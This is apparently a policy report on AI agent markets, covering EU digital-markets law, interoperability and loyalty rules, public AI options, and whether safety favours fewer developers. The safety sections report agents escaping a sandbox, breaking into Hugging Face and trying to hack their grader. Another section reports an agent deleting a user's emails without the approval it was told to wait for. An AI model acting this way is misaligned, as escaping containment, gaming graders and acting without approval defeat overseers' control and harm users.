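**Search engine.** On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on illegal content and risks to society. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess such risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of its advertisements. The DSA does not require OpenAI to open ChatGPT to competitors, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched", since the DMA also covers search engines. The DSA designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, it applies to the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not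 to its conversational part.

The DMA defines a **virtual assistant** as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and then gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Lawmakers were thinking of voice assistants such as Alexa, but an agent that books a hotel fits the definition well. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* considers this the most suitable category for agents. It also points out that an annex to the DMA counts developers who make their apps accessible through the assistant as business users, but leaves out businesses whose websites an agent visits by itself. OpenAI's dots, for example, connect to just over 4,000 apps. Even if a different European company had made each one, dots would have fewer than half of the 10,000 business users required. If every hotel and shop that a dot visited counted, dots could easily pass that threshold.

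**Browser.** Perplexity's Comet is plainly a browser, but Perplexity would have to meet the same size threshold as any other company to count as a gatekeeper. OpenAI no longer offers its own browser, Atlas.

Muse launched only in the United States, and the Commission can't rely on Meta's size to regulate it, because each service needs enough European users of its own to be covered. Gemini on Android is already partly covered, because Google's duties as the owner of Android extend to how it treats its own assistant there.

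ChatGPT is therefore outside the DMA in December 2026, but could well come under it later. If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2027 and took as long as it did with cloud services, it would decide in early 2028, and OpenAI would have to comply by that summer. Waiting for OpenAI to complete three qualifying years would delay this by only a few months.

### What would change if it did

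OpenAI's duties would depend on the category. This table follows Bostoen and Krämer's account of the main ones.

| Duty | Search engine | Virtual assistant | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank its own services no higher than similar ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give businesses access on fair terms | Yes | No | No |
| Share click and query data with rivals | Yes | No | No |
| Let users change default services | No | Yes | Yes |
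| Let outside products connect as well as its own do | No | Yes | No |
| Let users take their data elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The category matters a great deal to the shoe shop that paid an agent up to 15 of the 20 it earned on each sale. OpenAI would have a specific duty to offer the shop a fair fee if ChatGPT were classed as a search engine, but not if it were classed as a virtual assistant. As a virtual assistant, ChatGPT could not rank OpenAI's own services first.

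Gatekeepers in any category may not stop businesses from offering better prices elsewhere, a duty that would help the shop indirectly. The European Commission's *DMA Review* Q&A reports that hotels can now undercut Booking.com on their own websites. In the earlier example, such a discount lowered the highest fee the shop would accept from 15 to 12.

Data portability should make it easier for users to leave an agent, but probably less than one might expect. The portability duty covers data that users provide or generate through their activity, and it is unclear whether that includes what an agent has inferred about them.

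### Is the DMA ready for AI?

The Commission's review of the DMA, published on 28 April 2026, concludes that the law is fit for purpose and needs no amendment. It leaves generative AI off the DMA's list of services, but the Commission will consider designating some AI services as virtual assistants and may use its existing powers to update gatekeepers' duties.

The European Commission has moved further on cloud computing. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services to be designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Kirkwood expects this to help customers switch between cloud providers and between the software that runs on their clouds, but notes that few of the DMA's duties were written with cloud services in mind. The Commission is still investigating separately whether those duties suit cloud services.

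In the review, the Commission assessed a law that it enforces itself, after only two years. Its evidence of success includes a surge in the use of smaller browsers, as reported by the browsers' makers, and more than 40 companies that now use gatekeepers' data tools. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven cases over suspected breaches. Two had ended in fines and four were still running. But *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that six of the seven gatekeepers still probably break the rules far too often.

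Bostoen and Krämer reached a conclusion close to the Commission's in July 2025, calling the DMA "surprisingly ready for agentic AI". They argued that companies are most likely to shut out rival agents through phone operating systems, which the DMA already covers, and that its definition of a virtual assistant is wide enough to include agents. They suggested small changes, such as counting the businesses an agent visits unasked, and wanted virtual assistants to get the search data that Google must share with rival search engines. The Commission ordered Google to share such data on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). ICLE describes the aim as fair access to anonymised data for rival search engines, including chatbots with a search function.

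Their confidence does not extend to foundation models, which are not on the list. Bostoen and Krämer considered this omission acceptable in the market of 2025. A model maker that cut off another company's agent, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, would therefore not breach the DMA. The agent's developer would need a competition authority to prove that the model maker was dominant, which is hard when GPT, Claude and Gemini are such close substitutes.

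ICLE thinks the problem is more basic. Nearly every duty in the DMA stems from a past case against a large technology company, and many assume that the company both runs a platform and sells on it. An agent maker could become a gatekeeper without competing with its business users. For example, OpenAI doesn't sell shoes, so it has none to rank above a shoe shop's, but it could still charge the shop. This is a good objection, although it applies less to the duties on data, defaults and connections.

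ICLE is less convincing when it argues that most big technology companies are not serious competitors in models. It describes Amazon as largely outside that market and doubts that Meta has invested on the scale of the most successful newcomers. Amazon has since released Ergo, and Meta's forecast capital spending for 2026 is $135 billion. ICLE wants a separate policy for AI markets but does not say what rules that policy would include.

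The Open Markets Institute also disagrees with the Commission, but for the opposite reason. It calls the review a missed opportunity to act on cloud services and AI before the gatekeepers' power there becomes entrenched.

### The French authority's advice

The Autorité de la concurrence published its opinion on agents on 17 July 2026, the day after the Commission's Android order. It makes six recommendations:

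1. Public authorities should apply existing law fully and try soft law, such as guidance, before binding rules. Any new regulation should come from the EU.
2. Competition authorities should watch large companies' stakes in rival agent developers, users' ability to choose an agent other than the built-in one, and the criteria by which agents select and rank services.
3. They should also watch the marketplaces through which cloud companies offer models and agents. The Commission should consider designating these under the DMA and, if it does, guarantee developers fair access and visibility.
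4. Authorities should help users compare offers, by enforcing consumer law, informing the public and testing agents.
5. Companies should let other firms' agents work with their services, and let users change agents without losing much data or function.
6. Companies should develop the standards for agentic commerce openly, so that no dominant firm controls them.

The authority prefers existing law partly because new rules take so long to write that the technology may have changed by the time they apply. Most of the organisations it consulted also wanted stable rules. Some of them would be the targets of new rules, so their preference is weak evidence that new rules are unnecessary.

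The second recommendation is probably the most useful, because ranking criteria are what a provider controls most and outsiders can see least. The fifth and sixth depend on companies voluntarily giving up an advantage. Google did not give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini had until the Commission ordered it to, so portability between agents may need an order too.

### The United States and Britain

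The United States has no equivalent of the DMA, and its main test of antitrust law against a digital gatekeeper is the Google search case. Federal and state enforcers proved that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but the judge let it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want an appeals court to reverse that decision. The states want to ban Google from paying to be a phone's default search engine because it could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

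Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits" is never illegal. Google and the Justice Department have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

The appeal matters for AI because people increasingly ask assistants questions they once typed into a search engine, and because default placement helps assistants too. Google could also use money from its search monopoly to pay for Gemini's place on phones. But ChatGPT became the most widely used assistant while Google was paying for search defaults, so those payments did not keep out the most important newcomer.

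The Justice Department also won its case over Google's advertising technology, but in September 2026 the judge refused to break up that business and ordered changes in conduct instead. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges have found Google broke the law and left it with the means to do so again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. A judge might reply that a break-up is risky when AI is already changing how people search. Either way, an AI company can expect American courts to take years and then to prefer rules of conduct to a break-up.

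Britain has moved closer to the EU's approach by adopting its own law against unfair practices by digital platforms, with special rules for companies that have "strategic market status".

### Acting early or waiting

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi argue for acting early because keeping a market open to competitors is far easier than reopening it. Many competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that made today's largest platforms dominant. The same mistake could be harder to correct with agents, since every month of use adds to the history, permissions and habits that tie people to a provider.

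The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which products to regulate. In separate comments on the DMA, ICLE argues that generative AI has not settled on its main types of service, so rules written for today's most successful products could stop developers from trying other designs. OpenAI has already withdrawn Atlas, for example, which ICLE's white paper cites as a sign that assistants are turning into platforms. The market has also resolved some early concerns without regulation. If a regulator had designated OpenAI in 2023 because of its technical lead, that reason would have disappeared within about a year.

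The two sides disagree about how much of the harm from a tipped market could be undone later. Suppose the market has a 30 per cent chance of tipping if nobody acts, and tipping would do 100 units of harm. If later action could undo only a fifth of that harm, the expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × 80 = 24 units, so acting early is better unless it would lose more than 24 units' worth of innovation. If later action could undo four fifths, the expected harm from waiting is only 6 units. People who favour early action believe that late remedies fail, and the Google cases mostly support them. Their opponents believe that new technology eventually restores competition when courts can't, and ChatGPT's challenge to Google's search engine gives that view some support.

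Regulators need not treat every company the same way. Google, Meta and Amazon have established products and have already restricted rival agents, so the downsides of making them open up are fairly predictable and the benefit is clear. Imposing the full set of duties on OpenAI would be riskier while its share is falling and its products change every few months. But opening an investigation doesn't commit the Commission to any outcome, and an investigation takes about a year. If the Commission waits for proof that the market has tipped before opening one, people will have relied on the winning agent for well over a year before any duty applies.

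## Which new rules or public alternatives would spread control?

Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed rules that go beyond competition law and the DMA. Some would make an agent easier to leave or harder to block, some would require it to serve its user, and some would put part of the industry in public hands. Governments have tried very few of these ideas on AI, so the best evidence comes from telephones, banking and payments. Several of the proposals would not help the shoe shop, which earns 20 on each sale and can be charged up to 15 of that by an agent.

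### Moving an agent's memory

In the earlier example, changing agents took a user six hours, which let her provider charge $12.50 a month more than an equally good rival. A portability rule would make the old provider hand over her history, preferences, standing instructions and list of permissions in a form the new agent can load. If that cut the six hours to two, the provider could charge only about $4 a month more.

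Mobile number portability is the best-measured precedent. Since November 2003, Americans have been able to keep their phone number when they change carrier. The economist Minjung Park found in 2011 that this lowered average prices by about 1 per cent on plans with the fewest minutes, 5 per cent on mid-sized plans and 7 per cent on the largest.

An agent's memory is harder to transfer between providers than a phone number, which is only ten digits and works the same way on every network. The memory includes guesses about the user that may work only with one model, and facts about her friends, who never agreed to a transfer. If the law leaves out the guesses, she loses the part that took years to build. If it includes them, a rival benefits from the first provider's work, and providers have less reason to do that work well. Transfers also create a risk of theft. Criminals have moved victims'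 phone numbers to their own handsets to intercept bank codes, and a fraudulent transfer of an agent's memory would reveal far more.

The new agent also has to work with the user's apps. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) describes how Salesforce changed its terms so that Glean, an AI search tool, could not use data from Slack, Salesforce's messaging service. Boulos wants people to have a legal right to access their data and the systems that hold it. He works for Imbue, which makes agents and would benefit from such a right.

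Open banking is the closest precedent for this. Since 2018, Britain's nine largest banks have had to let authorised companies use common APIs to read a customer's account and make payments from it, if the customer agrees. Tania Babina and colleagues studied such policies in 49 countries and found that venture capital investment in financial start-ups rose by about half after governments adopted them. Open banking took about six years to reach ten million users in Britain. The number of people switching current accounts stayed at around a million a year, so open banking mostly led people to add a second service rather than leave their bank.

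Bank data are unusually uniform. Each payment has a date, an amount and a recipient, and a financial regulator vets every company that requests the data. Agents' requests to apps are much less predictable. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. They compare this to the first smartphone APIs, which let app makers copy personal data freely. Apple and Google gave users control only after several years, a series of scandals and action by the FTC. Interoperability rules without security standards could lead to the same problem with passwords and payment cards.

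### A right to choose who acts in an account

Amazon can block the AI agent Muse even when a customer wants it to shop for her. Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether an agent gets access. They define a delegation right as a user's right to let software do what she may already do in her own account, within limits she sets and with permission she can withdraw. This right does not entitle the agent to access the platform on its own behalf.

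Three arrangements could determine which agents get access to a platform. If the platform decides, it can keep out dangerous agents but also rivals, and people invest less in agents that it might block. If the user decides, investment recovers, but the user's agent may overload the site or expose other people's data without its maker bearing any of the harm. Under the third arrangement, certified delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets a published standard and may refuse the rest.

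In Zhang and Xu's simulation, loosely modelled on the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the economic loss was 20.2 per cent when the platform decided and 9.6 per cent under certified delegation. They chose illustrative parameters, so these figures are not estimates for any real company. The ranking is more informative, because certified delegation performed best in 13 of 14 versions of the model. Nearly all of the gain came from more investment in agents, with very little from lower risk.

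Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, introduced in July, would give users in the United States the right to act through AI agents on large platforms. The June draft would require any platform with more than 50 million American customers to let registered agents do what the user can do. The platform could charge heavy users a fee in proportion to its costs and risks. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to explain why to the agent's provider and report the refusal to the FTC, which could overrule it. The draft also counts AI services as platforms, so OpenAI would probably have to admit other companies' agents to ChatGPT.

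Telephone customers won a similar right in 1968, when the Federal Communications Commission overruled AT&T's ban on equipment made by others in the Carterfone case. AT&T had argued that such equipment could damage the network. It then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting other companies' equipment. The right of access was much less useful while AT&T controlled the safety test. The commission ended this in the late 1970s by letting manufacturers register equipment that met public technical standards, and the market for answering machines and modems opened up.

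Agents are harder to certify than telephones because their behavior can change after the test, when the maker updates the model. They can also do more damage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident supports the bill's provisions on audit records and on cutting off malicious agents, but it isn't an argument against delegation itself, because those agents needed no right of access to do harm. The firm adds that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent misreads "book a good hotel in New York" and reserves something far too expensive.

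Whoever certifies agents will have considerable power over the market. Zhang and Xu think that platforms know their own systems best but have a motive to fail rivals, and that governments may update standards too slowly, so they lean towards independent auditors under public supervision. Warner's June draft would disqualify a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider, but three big providers could each pay a third of a certifier's costs without breaking that rule. Those providers might then favour expensive tests, which would burden smaller rivals more. A $200,000 audit costs 2 cents per user for an agent with ten million users and $20 per user for one with 10,000.

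### Equal terms from model makers

Even an agent with access to websites can do little if its model supplier cuts it off. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call for neutrality rules for foundation models. A model maker could still build its own applications, but it could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, drop a customer for competing with it, or use customers' data to copy their products. Under such rules, Anthropic could not have singled out Windsurf because of OpenAI's planned takeover. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could have cut supply to all its customers and its own Claude Code by the same proportion.

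The rule has to make it unprofitable for a model maker to refuse to supply rival tools. In the earlier example, a model maker earned $5 a month on each user of a rival tool and $15 on each user of its own. If half of the rival's users would switch to the model maker's tool, the model maker would gain $2.50 a month per user by cutting the rival off, or $30 million a year if the rival has a million users. If a regulator catches half of such cases, the fine has to exceed $60 million for each year the rival is cut off.

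Cutting off a rival is visible, but slower answers for rivals or a month's head start for the in-house agent would be much harder to prove. Even an equal price can hurt rivals. If a model maker charges every coding tool $30 per user, including its own, the payment from its own tool stays within the company, while independent toolmakers have to pay another company.

Britain dealt with a similar problem in telecoms. From 2006 Openreach, a separate division of BT, had to offer BT's own broadband business and its rivals the same products, prices and ordering systems. The number of BT lines connected to rivals' own equipment rose from about 200,000 at the end of 2005 to more than five million three years later, though lower wholesale prices also helped. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found in 2015 that this kind of entry increased broadband take-up only in the early years,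 but continued to improve broadband quality.

The usual objection is that companies will invest less if they must share the results. In a 2012 study of about 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries, Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller found that stricter access rules discouraged investment by the established companies. This could matter more for AI because a frontier model falls behind within months and its maker has to pay for the next one, whereas BT's copper wires were already in the ground. A neutrality rule that lets the model maker set the price would discourage investment less than one that also sets the price.

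### Splitting models from agents

Separation would go further by barring model makers from running agents. Kapoor and colleagues think that limits on vertical integration could greatly help newcomers. A model maker without its own agent would earn nothing when users left another company's agent, so it would have no reason to cut that company off, and regulators would no longer have to look for subtle delays.

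The best-known example is the break-up of AT&T in 1984, which separated local telephone networks from long-distance service and equipment. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that patenting by American inventors in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent afterwards, mostly at companies that had not belonged to AT&T's Bell System.

However, AT&T's local networks had almost no substitutes, whereas an agent maker can choose from several models. Separation would also bring back the double margin that an integrated company avoids, and make it harder to train a model and an agent to work well together. The line between model and agent is also hard to draw, because ChatGPT began as little more than a model with a text box. For now, neutrality seems the more proportionate remedy. The case for separation would be much stronger if one company's models pulled well ahead of the rest.

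### A duty to serve the user

An AI agent with access to every hotel site can still choose the hotel that pays its provider most. In the Open Markets Institute's report, Hubbard proposes that AI agents doing the work of human agents should have the same duties as estate agents or lawyers. She also wants audits and the kind of protection from surveillance that AI companies' corporate customers already get.

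Software can't owe anyone a duty, though. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technical label and that a system without legal personality can neither accept a duty nor answer for breaking it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy the agent. They would have to disclose referral fees, avoid steering users towards their own products when that would harm the users, and use what they learn only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise. They would also need explicit consent for sensitive actions, such as large payments. The duty would cover only the delegated task and would begin with sectors such as health and finance.

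Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that these obligations hold whether or not the user is harmed. That is useful in practice because the harm to one person is usually too small to sue over. If an agent sends a million people to hotels that cost $15 too much, they lose $15 million in total, but few would sue over $15, and most would never find out. Under Warner's June draft, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, and users could not waive the duties by agreeing to the terms of service.

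Some evidence suggests that such duties work for human advisers. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, by American advisers with and without a fiduciary duty. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $250 on savings of $100,000. But the charges on an annuity are in the contract, where researchers can compare them. When an agent leaves out a hotel, the only record may be in its provider's logs, so the duty depends on somebody having the right to inspect them. An auditor could also submit the same request many times and compare the results for hotels that pay commission with those for hotels that don't.

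Disclosure would be cheaper than a real duty, but in the bookshop experiment warnings and labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence. Davis Wright Tremaine expect a duty to strain business models based on advertising and push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees, so users would have to pay for some agents that are now free. The duty would also do little about accidental bias, unless courts decided that a careful provider has to test for it.

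### Agents outside the big companies

Kapoor and colleagues would prefer agents that have no conflict of interest to police. Their "agent advocates" would run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud and act only for that user. An advocate could merge the user's social media feeds, block attempts at tracking, or decide whether an article is worth a few cents and, if so, pay for it. Agent advocates need open-weight models because a company that sells access to a closed model can change its mind about offering it.

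OpenClaw, which keeps its memory on the user's device, already comes fairly close. It also shows that giving users control doesn't make an agent safe. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, but it deleted them without approval.

Someone also has to pay for the computing power. At the French authority's estimate of $1.20 per complex task, a person who delegates 30 tasks a month would use $36 of computing power, and many people would prefer a free agent from Meta. Covering that cost for ten million people would take about $4.3 billion of government money a year. That is a lot for a new public programme, but less than 1 per cent of what the five biggest builders of data centres are forecast to spend in 2026.

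Advocates would also need shared institutions. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that show whom an agent acts for, and clearing houses that would check transactions for fraud and collusion. They don't expect clearing houses to become new platforms, because each would have only one function. This is too optimistic, since they model the idea on payment systems, and card companies have gained a good deal of power over sellers while performing only one function. They concede that a company that starts by building advocates could later turn them into platform agents, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed.

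A more modest idea is to spread work among many models. In *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, several of whom work for the routing company Martian, propose independent "judges" that rate models and "routers" that send each request to the most suitable one. A small developer with an excellent legal model would then get legal questions. Routing would weaken model makers, but whoever runs a popular router would decide which models get customers.

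### Public models and computing power

Kapoor and colleagues also want democracies to fund public models and affordable computing power, partly because today's open models depend on decisions by a few American executives and the Chinese government. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025, with open weights, data and code. But making a good model available is evidently not enough to draw users away from closed ones. Apertus has not become a rival to ChatGPT, and Brookings cites research which found that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, even though open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable.

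Brazil's payment system, Pix, is a more encouraging precedent. The central bank launched it in November 2020, and two thirds of adults had used it within about 15 months. Angelo Duarte and colleagues reported in 2022 that Pix cost merchants 0.22 per cent of a payment on average, compared with more than 1 per cent for debit cards and about 2.2 per cent for credit cards. It spread quickly because the central bank required every large bank to offer it, so it appeared in apps people already had. A public agent would probably need similar help, such as a guaranteed place among the assistants on new phones.

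However, payments are simple and always work the same way, so the central bank did not have to rebuild Pix every few months to keep up with Google. A public agency offering an AI agent could avoid such frequent rebuilding by running someone else's open-weight model, which would be adequate for ordering groceries but perhaps not for difficult work. The agency would also hold records of what citizens buy and read, so it would need encryption that the government itself could not break.

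Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests that the government could take over the two companies if they fail financially. This would be a quicker route to a public frontier model because the government would own leading models without having to catch up. But it would also give the government the combination of AI and state power that Amodei and Hadshar warn about.

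### Public shares in AI companies

A government could own part of AI companies rather than run them. President Trump said in June 2026 that his administration was exploring this. According to the R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, as Wu (2026) describes it in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, would claim half of every "systemically important" company, from chipmakers to AI developers, and pay the proceeds to all Americans each year.

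Shares address the concentration of wealth, but for a half share to pay each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year, the companies would need to distribute $680 billion in annual profits, more than ten times Anthropic's annual revenue in August 2026. Whether shares also spread control depends on who votes them. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power or contracts, which would bring in money but leave the executives in charge. Voting shares would give the government a say, moving control from a few companies to a few officials.

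*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public ownership overlook its civic benefits. Opposition comes from left and right. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls the idea "fundamentally unworkable", although the institute wants tougher action against AI companies than almost anyone. ICLE's *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* objects that the state would become part owner of companies that shape what Americans read and believe. The US government already has stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these as attempts to gain control, with no plan for giving it up.

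Many European telephone companies were still partly state-owned when governments opened the market to competition, and regulators set the fees that new entrants paid to connect to their networks. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman found in 2006 that these fees were higher where the state owned more of the established company, though the difference was smaller where the regulator was independent. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would lose money whenever it made OpenAI's agents compete harder.

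### What happens to the shoe shop's fee

The shop accepts a fee of up to 15 because it would lose 75 of its 100 customers on agent A if it refused. The table shows how each remedy would affect that fee, using invented but consistent numbers.

| Remedy | What it changes | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|
| Portability, if customers still use one agent each | Which agent a customer uses | 15 |
| Portability, if 50 of the 75 also use agent B | Sales the shop can recover through B | 10 |
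| Right to choose an agent | Which websites agents can enter | 15 |
| Neutrality or separation | Which agents survive, and their costs | 15 |
| Duty to serve the user | Sales that agent A may divert | 3 to 15 |
| Advocate or public agent that charges shops nothing, if 50 of the 75 also use it | Price of the alternative | 5 |
| Public shares | Who receives the fee | 15 |

Portability helps the shop only when it leads people to use two agents. If 40 customers move from A to B, the shop faces two agents that can each charge 15. Open banking is reassuring because people mostly added services rather than switching.

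A right to choose an agent doesn't change the fee, because the shoe shop already wants the agent's customers. It might weaken a large retailer, which could no longer threaten to block the agent. Neutrality and separation keep more agents in the market, but they don't lower the fee while each customer uses only one agent. They matter more once customers use several and competition pushes the fee down to an agent's costs. For example, if agent A's owner charges agent B 3 per sale for its model when a fair price would be 1, neither agent has to charge less than 3.

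A duty of loyalty could have the largest effect. Suppose that 60 of the 75 customers are clearly better off with this shop's shoes. A loyal agent would have to keep recommending the shoes to those 60 even if the shop refused to pay. The shop would then risk only 15 sales instead of 75, and the highest fee would fall in proportion, from 15 to 3. But if another shop sells the same shoes at the same price, the agent can switch without hurting any customers, and the highest fee stays at 15. An agent that bargains hard with shops and passes the money to its users may serve them very well.

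None of these proposals limits the fee directly. Warner's June draft restricts what platforms charge agents, but a shop needs protection from what agents charge it. Governments have capped such fees before. Since 2015, the EU has limited the fees that banks collect on consumer card payments to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. When the United States capped debit card fees in 2011, banks recovered part of the lost income by charging account holders more. With a cap of 3 per sale, agent A would collect 300 from the shop's 100 sales instead of 1,500, and it would probably try to recover the other 1,200 through subscriptions or through advertisements that shops feel obliged to buy. A start-up that planned to rely on commissions might not launch. A regulator would also have to know what it costs an agent to handle a sale, which is hard to estimate while few agents complete purchases and their costs change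 every few months.

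## Does making AI safe require fewer and larger developers?

Open-weight models, public agents and rights of access would all make capable AI available to more people. People who worry about monopoly want this, but those who worry about engineered diseases or AI-run cyberattacks have reason to fear it. Some safety measures favour large developers, but most can work even if there are many developers. An agreement among the largest companies to slow down could also look a lot like a cartel.

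### Why fewer might be safer

Inspectors can watch three companies more closely than thirty, and having fewer developers can lower the risk of disaster even if all of them are equally careful. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is 3 per cent with three developers and 26 per cent with thirty (1 − 0.99³⁰). This second argument applies only when one failure can harm everybody, as an engineered disease could. If a failure harms only a developer's own customers, dividing the same customers among more developers doesn't raise the expected number of victims.

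Rivalry can also make each developer less careful. Suppose two companies could each spend three more months testing a new model. If they release at the same time, early or late, each earns $10 billion. If only one tests, it earns $6 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. Each company's testing also saves each company an expected $3 billion in damage, since an accident at either would bring lawsuits and new rules for both. Each ends up with $16 billion if both test and $10 billion if neither does. But whatever its rival does, a company gains $1 billion by skipping the tests, so neither tests. A single company that owned both models would test them.

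Using a more general model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in 2016 that extra teams can increase the danger of an AI race. The Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* reports a similar conclusion.

Large profits can pay for safety work. When rivals cut prices until they barely cover costs, safety research is one of the easiest expenses to drop, because customers can't see what they have lost. But nothing obliges a very profitable company to spend the money on safety.

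### What rivals are good for

A lone developer might still take too many risks. The single company in the example tests its models because an accident would cost it money, but it can't lose more than it is worth. If an epidemic did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion would bear at most a tenth of that.

A lone developer would also be harder to regulate. Officials who doubt a company's claim that a safeguard is impractical can check whether its rivals have implemented it. With only one developer, they would depend on that developer for information and expertise. If most hospitals and banks relied on its models, officials could hardly order it to switch off a faulty one.

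Rivals have both the knowledge and the motive to point out each other's faults. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described how the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. It added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Competition for staff can also help, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

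The EU's competition chief says competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is probably right about risks that customers or employees can see. A bank can leave a supplier whose agent deletes its files, but it can't tell whether the supplier's model has made an epidemic slightly more likely, and most of the victims would not be the supplier's customers anyway. Competition is therefore least effective against the disasters that most worry advocates of a slowdown.

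### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that by June 2026 Anthropic's research institute had said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

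In his September essay, Amodei turned this into a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, though he did not propose to stop training them.

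The second step is legally awkward because competitors normally aren't allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, publicly backed his proposals the same day, 12 September. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption.

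Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies. They argue that the public exchange was part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The hard part will be proving an agreement, because American courts require more than evidence that rivals said or did similar things. But even a weak case costs money to defend and could discourage companies from discussing safety.

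Senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June shows what limits such an exemption might have. Companies would lose their protection if the attorney general or the FTC found that they were not acting in good faith, and people could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

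The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration was accusing them of seeking protection from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using fear to crush his competition. President Trump raised nearly the opposite objection to AI regulation, asking why the industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them.

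Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers depends on which companies it binds. At the 4.4-month lag that Mozilla estimated, a closed developer that releases a better model every six months is ahead of open-weight models for about 8.8 months of the year. If it released one only once a year and open developers still took 4.4 months to match it, it would be ahead for only 4.4 months. A pact that bound only the leaders would save them the cost of some models and ease the competition among them, but it would also help Moonshot and other outsiders catch up. "Moat-digging" better describes rules that also hold back companies outside the pact.

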